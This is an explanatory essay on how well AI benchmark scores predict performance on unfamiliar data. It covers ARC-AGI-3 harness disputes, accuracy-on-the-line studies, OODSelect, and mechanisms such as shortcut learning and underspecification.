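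Together, the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Neither score is comparable with the official 7.8%, which comes from the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem, because it compares OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2%.

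The low score in July partly reflected a real failure to generalise, but the test setup made it look much worse. On the public games, the official harness reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about two thirds. Even with its memory restored, the model scored below the average human tester, who scored 48% according to OpenAI. The human average is so far below 100% partly because the baseline for each level includes only people who completed it, while anyone who gave up gets nothing for the remaining levels.

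GPT-6 Astra's results fit OpenAI's explanation. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards. Extra reasoning seems to help most when a model has to keep rediscovering information it had already found.

### Is a developer's own harness a fair test?

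ARC Prize deliberately chose a plain harness. In its report, it compares the ideal test to a person walking into a testing centre unprepared, and warns that people can put much of their own intelligence into software built for the benchmark. A single setup also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

In early experiments, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. The foundation took this as evidence that such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. That seems slightly too strong, since TR87 wasn't one of the three games either, so the harness carried over to some games and not to others. The Duke harness also let the model search its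 own history with code, so the jump on TR87 may have been an early sign of the memory problem that OpenAI described in July.

Purpose-built software can raise scores much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. In July 2026 this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games to 95.35% without changing the model itself. They ran any game that scored below 80% a second time, with higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. Anyone can study the public games, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the model handles new tasks. It does show that the model could do most of the necessary reasoning when software organised its work.

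The Decoder reported that Chollet, in his reply to OpenAI, ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue". ARC Prize's testing policy now allows both harnesses and uses them to answer different questions.

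This seems the right outcome. The foundation compares models with people, who remember what they were thinking one move ago, so there is good reason to let models do the same. Deployed models also retain their reasoning, so the Provider Adapter score is the better guide to how they will handle new tasks. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions, although it partly measures how well a model takes notes.

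The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the benchmark supports only the rise in the standard score. But the harness cannot fully explain the 99.9% score. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same settings in July and reached only 38.3%, on games that were apparently easier for it. The official score of OpenAI's best model in the standard harness also rose, from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

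### Systems that run offline

The ARC Prize 2026 results, announced on 4 December, come from a different kind of system. The competition's rules require open-source entries that run without internet access, so contestants cannot use GPT or Claude. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, a score that EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also gives. Three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

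*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which uses an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to fit on limited hardware. In each ARC-AGI-3 game, an agent tests ideas about the rules with short bursts of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code to files, which it can still read after the earlier conversation is gone. The system never trains on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which is separate from the final private ranking.

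Tufa Labs' 72.56% is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard harness, but contestants knew the format and spent months building agents for it. Their success shows that people can engineer a system to handle new games of this type on modest hardware, which is a weaker result than a general-purpose model handling them unprepared.

The ARC-AGI-2 result calls for even more caution as evidence of how models handle new tasks, because the puzzles have kept the same format since 2019 and developers can generate unlimited training puzzles. The winners of the 2025 contest trained a small model on synthetic puzzles. This year, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A network that small can store little general knowledge, so most of its score presumably comes from training on similar puzzles.

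### What a near-perfect score shows

GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 rules out a hidden cluster of failures within the test. Each of the 55 games has a weight of 1/55, so complete failure on just one would have lowered the score by 1.8 points, and missing only the final level of a ten-level game would have lowered it by about a third of a point. Astra must have finished essentially everything, including games whose mechanics were new to it as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the game. Whatever its training data contained, this is strong evidence that by September 2026 a frontier model could discover the rules of a small unfamiliar world by experiment, in about as few steps as a person.

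It is harder to establish how unfamiliar the games were. One in-house studio made all of them with the same software and design rules. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* found the released games to be deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The harness in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) gives its agent a description that fits every game, namely that the world is deterministic and later levels usually extend earlier ones. A model could learn the same facts from the 25 public games, which had been available for more than five months when Astra's scores appeared. Astra's developer could also have trained it on thousands of imitations. Outsiders cannot check this, so they cannot tell whether the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% came from better general reasoning, practice on similar games, or both.

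ARC Prize watches for overfitting by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games, but the comparison is hard to interpret because its April report describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, whereas its current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games. The foundation mainly guards against overfitting by continuing to replace the test. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

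Counting actions also leaves out other kinds of efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 per game. Astra had also been trained on a large part of the internet, far more text than the testers could have read. Chollet's definition concerns how much experience a system needs, so the number of moves captures only part of it. The Next Web reports that ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

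The games also leave out much of what makes new situations difficult elsewhere. Nothing changes until the player acts, the screen is provided as exact data, and the player can usually try again. RoboQuest's simulated kitchens lack most of these features. In those kitchens, GPT-6 Astra nearly always solved the puzzle box, the task most like an ARC-AGI-3 game, but it failed most attempts at the other nine tasks, which also required searching drawers, reading labels and handling objects. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but still gets a few of the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong nearly every time.

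## Does a better score on familiar data predict a better score on unfamiliar data?

Many of the failures described so far came from models with excellent benchmark scores. Those scores could still help someone choose between two models if the one with the higher score also does better on new kinds of data, even when both do worse there than on the benchmark.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. They trained each model on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then measured its accuracy on two test sets, one from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) and one from elsewhere (out-of-distribution, or OOD), and plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model.

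Existing theory gave little reason to expect a pattern, because it only limited how far apart the two accuracies could be, and the limit was loose when the datasets differed a lot. Yet the points often fell almost exactly on a line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later imitation of CIFAR-10, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in OOD accuracy. For 162 models that classified satellite images and were tested on images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as modern neural networks. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved it along the same line.

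The line is straight only after a change of scale called the *probit transform*. An accuracy can't exceed 100%, so equal steps become harder near the top, and going from 98% to 99% halves the errors while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them. The probit transform stretches the scale near its ends to allow for this. It replaces an accuracy with the number of standard deviations below which that share of a bell curve lies, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. If Φ is the function that converts standard deviations back into shares, the line is

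OOD accuracy = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + offset).

With an invented slope of 0.9 and offset of −0.5, a model that scores 80% in-distribution will score 60% out-of-distribution. One that scores 95% will score 84%, and one that scores 99% will score 94%. The models keep the same ranking, but all of them lose accuracy. The lines Miller and colleagues found also differed from equal accuracy on both kinds of data, often with a substantial drop. Such a line helps in choosing between models, but it doesn't mean that any of them is good enough to use on the new data.

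Miller and colleagues also proved that a line appears in a simple mathematical case. Suppose the two classes are clouds of points in a very high-dimensional space. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and adds a random change to the direction that separates them. The probit of a linear classifier's OOD accuracy is then approximately α/γ times the probit of its in-distribution accuracy. The proof requires the random change to be unrelated to the classifiers. The line could disappear if an adversary who knew the classifiers chose the change. A shift that removes a pattern the best models depend on seems closer to an adversary's choice than to a random one.

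### Why people took the line as good news

If the line held for every shift, the best model on ordinary test data would also be the best elsewhere, so choosing a model would be easy, and improving ordinary accuracy would improve robustness too. The line also seemed to show that spurious correlations, patterns that predict the right answer in training data but not in other data, rarely mattered. A model that recognised cows by the grass behind them should gain accuracy on familiar photographs and lose it on photographs of cows on beaches, which would make the line slope downwards.

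In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, MIT researcher Olawale Salaudeen describes a tendency in the field to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Miller and colleagues did not claim this. They answered "No" to the question of whether researchers should work only on in-distribution performance, because some of their own tests showed no linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data.

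The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for tumour detection. Among models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95%. Simple changes to images could also weaken the pattern. When the team added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 test images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

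*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) goes further and argues that the line is itself a sign of a weak test. It attributes the line in popular OOD test sets to their leaving out harmful shifts in spurious correlations.

### The choice of models can hide a downward slope

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had compared too narrow a range of models. They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, from ten random starting points and for one to ten passes through the data. They also used a training method that pushes copies of a model to rely on different features.

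For nearly all of the ten networks, the team found a range in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. Standard training produced only small differences in in-distribution accuracy, but the downward trend was obvious among models trained to differ from one another. It disappeared when the team plotted all ten networks together using only the standard models trained for ten passes. The team found similar trade-offs, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

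The correlation between the two accuracies therefore depends on which models are compared and on the data, including the training data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to turn the correlation negative.

Sometimes in-distribution scores are too similar to show which model will do best on unfamiliar data. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) describes five training runs of DistilBERT, a small language model, on a widely used collection of real and fake news. It reports F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. All five runs scored almost exactly 1 on validation data but averaged 0.26 on topics missing from training. Much of the drop came from a badly placed cut-off between the two classes, since the best possible cut-off would have given 0.80.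 But nobody could have used the validation scores to find that cut-off or pick the best of the five runs.

Accuracy on the worst subgroup, rather than the average, may not predict performance on unfamiliar data either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tested models on data in which the link between a text's source and its label had changed, and found that worst-group accuracy in-distribution did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy out-of-distribution. That comparison used only five random seeds.

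In-distribution accuracy may still be the best guide available. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compared ways of deciding when to stop training a model that would be tested on new combinations of known attributes. In-distribution accuracy usually worked better than the alternatives, including accuracy on a combination held out for the purpose. Even so, the version chosen this way scored 9.26 points below the best version on average.

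### Searching the test data for exceptions

Teney and colleagues varied the models. OODSelect, the method that Salaudeen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, searches among the test items instead. It looks for a part of the OOD test set on which the line slopes downwards, and works as follows:

1. Train many different models on the same in-distribution data. The team trained between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, from older image networks such as AlexNet to vision transformers, and from BERT to GPT-2 for text.
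2. Measure each model's accuracy on fresh in-distribution data, and record which OOD items it gets right.
3. Choose a subset size, S, and give every OOD item a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted items as low as possible. A penalty keeps the weights adding up to about S, and most of them end up close to 0 or 1.
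5. Calculate the correlation on the chosen items again, using models that played no part in the search.

The quantity to minimise in the fourth step is

correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The team repeated the search for many subset sizes and recommended reporting the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

In the most striking result, models were trained on four public collections of chest X-rays to distinguish films with any abnormal finding from films with none. The OOD test used a fifth collection of 71,433 films from another institution. Across models, the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on all the new films but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, more than three quarters of the total. On that subset, models that scored better on the familiar data tended to do worse.

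The table covers all seven test sets. Its figures come from the paper's detailed results, where the correlation for the 55,000 X-rays is −0.46 instead of −0.60. The last column uses only the models' rankings, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| OOD test set | Items | Correlation, all items | Largest subset at −0.3 or lower | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
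| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
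| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

In the wildlife test, models trained on photographs from three camera locations had to name the animals at a fourth. From the fourth location, 1,000 photographs were selected because models that scored better on the familiar locations tended to score worse on them. The correlation between the two scores was −0.77. The selected photographs tended to show animals partly hidden or in infrared, such as a bobcat behind a plant. The rest looked more like the training data, with the animal in the centre and in daylight.

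The search doesn't always find much. In PACS, models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons were tested on sketches. Only 250 sketches qualified, and the rank correlation on them was still positive. It was also positive for the tissue images from hospital 5. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive their results, which fits the X-rays and the comments but not PACS or the hospital 5 images.

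#### How a minority of the films can set the trend

The other 23% of the X-rays could turn a negative correlation into a strongly positive one because, in a weighted average, a large difference on a small part can outweigh a small difference on a large part. Suppose model A scores 80% in-distribution and model B scores 90%. On 77% of the new X-rays, A is slightly better, with 76% against 74%. On the remaining 23%, B is far better, with 90% against 60%. B's overall score on the new X-rays is therefore higher, at 77.7% against 72.3%.

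A hospital in this example should still choose B if every error is equally serious. A correlation measures how consistently one quantity falls as another rises, but not how far it falls, so a correlation of −0.60 could accompany a large or trivial loss of accuracy. The loss matters most if the films on which B does worse belong to patients for whom an error is especially dangerous.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the study, says in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the model with the best average score could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. That can happen, but the correlations don't show that it usually does. With a correlation of −0.3 or −0.5, a model can easily be good on both parts.

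### Would a search always find such a subset?

With 71,433 films to choose from, a computer could probably find some collection on which a given set of good models does badly. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) introduced an earlier example, CIFAR-10-Neg, which was also built by selecting images, from a version of CIFAR. It remains to be shown whether the chosen items reveal anything more than that a search can find them.

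As their main safeguard, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations. If the subset had only reflected chance errors by the first group, the slope should have disappeared in the last group.

Models within the same family might still make the same accidental errors, so the team repeated the X-ray experiment with separate families, for example using one type of network for the search and vision transformers for the final test. The negative correlation weakened but did not disappear.

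They also compared the chosen subsets with others of the same size:

- **Random items** kept the positive correlation. For 55,000 X-rays, it was 0.84.
- **The items that most models got wrong** gave a correlation near zero when the subset was small, probably because almost no model got any of them right and there was nothing to correlate. At 55,000 X-rays, it was also 0.84. General difficulty therefore doesn't explain the X-ray result.
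- **The images least similar to the training data**, according to a standard image model, often gave positive correlations as well. Looking unfamiliar was not enough to reverse the slope.

These controls make the X-ray result hard to dismiss as chance, but two problems remain. First, the team held back models but not images. The search and the final test used the same films, so the experiment shows that new models have trouble with those films, but not that the next 71,433 patients will include a similar group. Second, to find such a group in advance, a hospital would need to know what the group's films have in common. The team found that one category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, was more common in the subset (68% against 61%), but that difference is too small to be much help in identifying these patients. Automatic descriptions of the subsets of photographs,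 such as "frost" and "motion blur", were inconsistent.

The cause of the downward slopes is also uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute them to spurious correlations, but annotation shift, in which two hospitals label the same film differently, could also produce them. A model that had learned the labelling rule of the four training collections especially well would do worse on films labelled differently in the fifth, even if it had learned nothing spurious. The researchers list annotation guidelines among the differences between their sources. Testing other types of network can't distinguish between these explanations, because every model learned from the same labels.

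Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive correlation is "often an artifact" of combining different kinds of OOD items, but in the final conference version they wrote only that it "can be" one. The evidence supports the weaker wording, since the subsets ranged from three quarters of a test set to almost nothing.

### The pattern did not carry over to vision-language models

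For large multi-task models, a different experiment in the paper matters most. The team took vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, and tested them *zero-shot*, meaning without any training on the task's own dataset. On the subsets that had tripped up the other models, the correlations stayed positive:

| Subset from | Correlation for zero-shot models |
|---|---|
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 0.62 |
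| Sketches (PACS) | 0.78 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 |
| Tissue images | 1.00 |

Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness and offer two explanations. The vision-language models may never have trained on either part of the data, in which case both parts would be unfamiliar and the models could not have learned the shortcuts of one group of hospitals. Or, because many of these datasets are public, the models may have trained on all of them, which would make both parts familiar.

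These explanations are almost opposites, and the experiment can't distinguish them. Under either one, though, "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" describe the smaller models' training data, not that of the models under test. Miller and colleagues saw a related effect in 2021 when they applied models trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, to CIFAR-10 without further training. These models followed a different line from the CIFAR-10 models, with a smaller gap between the two test sets.

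The vision-language models may well have weak subsets of their own. The team chose its subsets from the errors of narrower models, so there is little reason to expect them to contain the worst cases for a model with different training. Repeating the search for frontier models would be difficult because it needs hundreds of varied models that share the same training data, and developers release only a few models each and rarely disclose what they were trained on. For now, OODSelect is strong evidence that a positive overall correlation can hide a negative one within subsets for models trained on one task, but it gives only a reason to suspect the same of large models.

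### Does success on one unfamiliar test carry over to another?

If in-distribution scores are an uncertain guide, developers can test directly on unfamiliar data. Most studies use a single OOD test set. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that does well on one such set is more likely to do well on another.

The researchers used natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They fine-tuned language models from two open families, OPT and OLMo 2, with between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model trained on up to 128 examples from one of two standard datasets, SNLI or MNLI. At several points during training, the researchers measured the model's accuracy on that dataset and on seven others.

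Plain correlations between the seven would be misleading, because a model that is learning the task at all will probably improve on most of them together. The team therefore calculated *partial correlations*, which remove the part of each OOD score that in-distribution accuracy can predict. For each OOD set d, they fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on d from in-distribution accuracy, then took the difference:

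e(d) = actual accuracy on d − predicted accuracy on d.

The partial correlation between two OOD sets is the correlation between their values of e over the course of training. Suppose that at one point in training a model scores 74% on set A, where the curve predicts 70%, and 57% on set B, where it predicts 60%. Then e is +4 points on A and −3 on B. If the two values usually have the same sign, the partial correlation is positive, and a model that does better than predicted on one set tends to do better than predicted on the other.

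No general pattern emerged. Scores on the same two test sets could have a strongly positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones. Final scores also varied widely between test sets. After training on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning, where guessing would give 50%. Which model did better also depended on the test set. OLMo 2 32B scored about the same as OPT 30B on MNLI and much better on PAWS (69.6%), but on SciTail, a set of science questions, it scored 60.7% against OPT's 76.8%.

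A likely reason is that the test sets are unfamiliar in different ways. Some contain new subject matter, while others use wording designed to defeat a particular shortcut.

Part of the inconsistency may be noise. On several test sets, the OPT models never scored far above chance, so the small changes in their scores during training may be random. The study also covers only one task and fairly small models, and Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the models' original training data included any of the test sets. The results don't contradict the common finding that stronger models tend to do better on most tests, because the partial correlations concern the success that general strength doesn't explain. In this study too, the largest model in each family was usually the best.

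An unfamiliar test set can even be less informative than a familiar one. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) ranked question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. It ranked them once by accuracy on other datasets, and once by how much accuracy fell when a known shortcut, such as looking for words shared by the question and the passage, no longer gave the answer.

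Agreement between the rankings, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, was above 0.8 for the TriviaQA dataset, 0.70 for SQuAD's own test questions, 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. One reason for the low agreement is that datasets can share shortcuts. A model trained on SearchQA depended on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as heavily as a model trained on SQuAD, so using those shortcuts could raise a model's score on SearchQA. The comparison somewhat favours SQuAD, because the team measured the shortcuts on SQuAD questions, but TriviaQA had the same disadvantage and still showed higher agreement. A developer who wants a new test set to expose a particular weakness has to check that the weakness doesn't raise scores on that test set.

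## Why do some inputs stay badly handled after training on many tasks?

A large model's failure on an unusual input is hard to explain when nobody outside the company that built it knows what it was trained on. The causes are easier to see in a small model trained from scratch on known data.

### A model that solves only scrambled puzzles

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with tiles numbered 1 to 15 and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to solve the puzzle. Each training text listed the squares of a random starting board, then the tile a solving program moved at each step, then a full stop. The model learned from a million of these texts to predict the next symbol.

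The model failed on only two of 3,000 new random sliding-tile boards. It can't have memorised the answers, since there are more than ten trillion possible boards. Yet when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

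Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million random boards would probably contain none. Every training solution passed through a nearly solved position just before its end, but almost none started from one. The model therefore had almost no practice at reading such a board from the opening symbols. A test of 3,000 random boards would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including one of these easy boards.

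### Training on the average

Developers usually train a model to reduce its average loss over the training data. If subgroup g makes up a share w(g) of the data and has an average loss of L(g), the total is

L = Σ w(g) L(g).

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the model's internal numbers (its weights) in the direction that lowers L fastest. Each subgroup influences that direction in proportion to its share. Badhe and colleagues describe the same effect for single facts, where the expected update from a fact is proportional to how often it appears in the training text. They add that updates from common material can overwrite what the model learned from rare material.

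Suppose 98% of the training data is in English and 2% is in Amharic, and a change to the model would lower the English loss by 0.01 but raise the Amharic loss by 0.40. The average loss would change by 0.98 × (−0.01) + 0.02 × 0.40 = −0.0018. Training favours this change, even though it harms Amharic forty times as much as it helps English. The easy puzzle boards make up only one three-millionth of the data, so a loss of 10 on every board would add only about 0.000003 to the average.

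This explains why a model learns rare inputs slowly, but not why it would never learn them. If the model has room for both languages, improving its Amharic still lowers its average loss, so with enough training it should learn Amharic. The trade-off matters when the model's size, the training time or the data is limited. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that larger models lose less of their rare knowledge.

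A model can also learn a rare fact and still fail to produce it. Many systems discard improbable next words when generating text, and the correct word for an obscure fact may be among them. Later training on human ratings can teach a model to avoid answering obscure questions.

### When the background predicts the label

Models are also more likely to fail on rare cases when a shortcut that works for common cases gives the wrong answer for rare ones. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why models use such shortcuts even when a perfectly reliable clue is available.

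Take 100 photographs of cows and camels. The animal's shape always identifies it, while the background does so in 95 of the photographs, because most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A simple classifier adds up two clues:

score = a × shape + b × background.

Shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A positive score means "cow". The loss on a photograph is e^(−m), where m is the score if the photograph shows a cow and the score multiplied by −1 if it shows a camel. A confident correct answer therefore has a loss near 0.

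Training starts with a and b at zero, so every photograph has the same loss and the same influence. All 100 photographs push the shape weight a upwards, while 95 push the background weight b upwards and five push it downwards. The first step therefore increases b by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 times as much as a. If the background matches the label in a fraction p of the photographs, the first step changes b by 2p − 1 times as much as a.

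If that first step makes a = 1 and b = 0.9, the loss is 0.15 on the typical photographs and 0.90 on the five unusual ones. Each unusual photograph now has about six times as much influence as a typical one, but there are nineteen times as many typical ones, so b keeps growing. It levels off at about 1.47, where the unusual photographs lower b as strongly as the typical ones raise it.

After that, only a keeps growing, and more and more slowly, because the losses have become small. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, in tasks like this, the background's influence relative to shape falls only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the training time. In the example, b is 20% of a after roughly 3,600 steps, 10% after 6 million and 5% after 14 trillion, so in practice developers stop training long before the shortcut has gone.

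The classifier still recognises a clearly visible camel on grass, because a is larger than b. It makes mistakes when the shape is faint. If b is 20% of a, for example, it will classify an animal in fog by its background when the animal's shape registers at less than a fifth of its normal strength.

Training for longer would not always help. Nagarajan and colleagues describe another mechanism, which depends on how hard the photographs are to tell apart by shape. A large collection includes more odd-looking animals than a small one, so classifying all of it by shape alone takes larger weights. Training tends towards the smallest weights that classify the photographs correctly. The weights can be smaller if the model uses the background for most photographs and relies heavily on shape only for the few exceptions.

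The proofs cover simple linear classifiers, but the team also tested neural networks. In one experiment, they started with equal numbers of images where an added clue matched the label and images where it contradicted the label. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Although the network saw no new images, it became more vulnerable to changes in the clue. The pneumothorax model that did worse on patients without a chest drain may well have learned its shortcut in a similar way, since most of the positive cases it saw had drains.

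### When the data allow several rules

In the cow example, the training data favour a partly wrong rule, but in other cases the data don't favour any rule over the others. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many different models with about the same score on held-out data from the same source.

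Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how long that person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.3 per day if β = 0.5 and D = 5 days, but also if β = 0.4 and D = 10 days. In the standard epidemic model, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 40% in the second. Fitting the early data more accurately can't show which forecast is right.

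To look for the same problem in image recognition, the team trained 50 networks on the ImageNet photographs. The networks differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. All scored about 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The ordinary scores did not predict which networks would do better on the pixelated images, so a developer who picked the network with the best ordinary score would effectively be picking at random.

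D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions of the system had similar scores on the test set, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera not used in the training data. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not fully explain the greater variation.

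When training data allows a shortcut, such as associating professions with genders, but doesn't require it, the random seed can affect whether a model uses it. Researchers used different seeds to train versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The models' scores on the ordinary test ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. But when the sentences mentioned a profession, the correlation between the models' gender associations and the actual share of women in that profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

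The 15-puzzle data are underspecified too, because a model that solves every board would have almost exactly the same training loss as one that solves only scrambled boards.

### Common answers and common tasks

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in existing text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that this has a lasting effect on models, which do better when the task is common or the answer is a common piece of text, even when neither should matter.

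For example, GPT-4 decoded 51% of shift-cipher messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable series of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so decoding is mechanical and should be no harder when the words are improbable.

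Bayes' rule suggests how this could happen:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common the answer is in general. If the model read the code perfectly, only the correct answer would fit. When it reads the code imperfectly, a common wrong answer can beat a rare correct one. For example, a correct answer that fits ten times as well as a wrong one but is a hundred times rarer loses by ten to one.

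This effect is weaker in reasoning models but still present. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show...*, tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

The effect of rare *tasks* was much smaller. Earlier models were far better at common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the first letters of words, than at rare variants, such as using the second letters. o1-preview did about equally well on both. The tests may have been too easy for it, since a gap appeared when the team made them harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse order.

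In March 2026, Sharma and Chopra tested newer models on a more extreme case in *EsoLang-Bench*. They wrote 80 short programming problems, and the best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript. They asked for the same programs in five obscure languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays. On GitHub, repositories labelled with these languages are 340 to more than 60,000 times rarer than those labelled Python. No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages, with or without worked examples and error messages.

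Rarity can't be the whole reason, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. A person who knew Brainfuck well would still take longer to write a sorting program in it than in Python. The result shows that a model that can solve a problem in one language may fail to solve it in another, but it doesn't separate the effect of scarce training data from the effect of a difficult language.

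### Tuning to one kind of problem

After the initial training on text, developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Reinforcement learning on a narrow set of problems can improve performance on similar problems and harm it on others.

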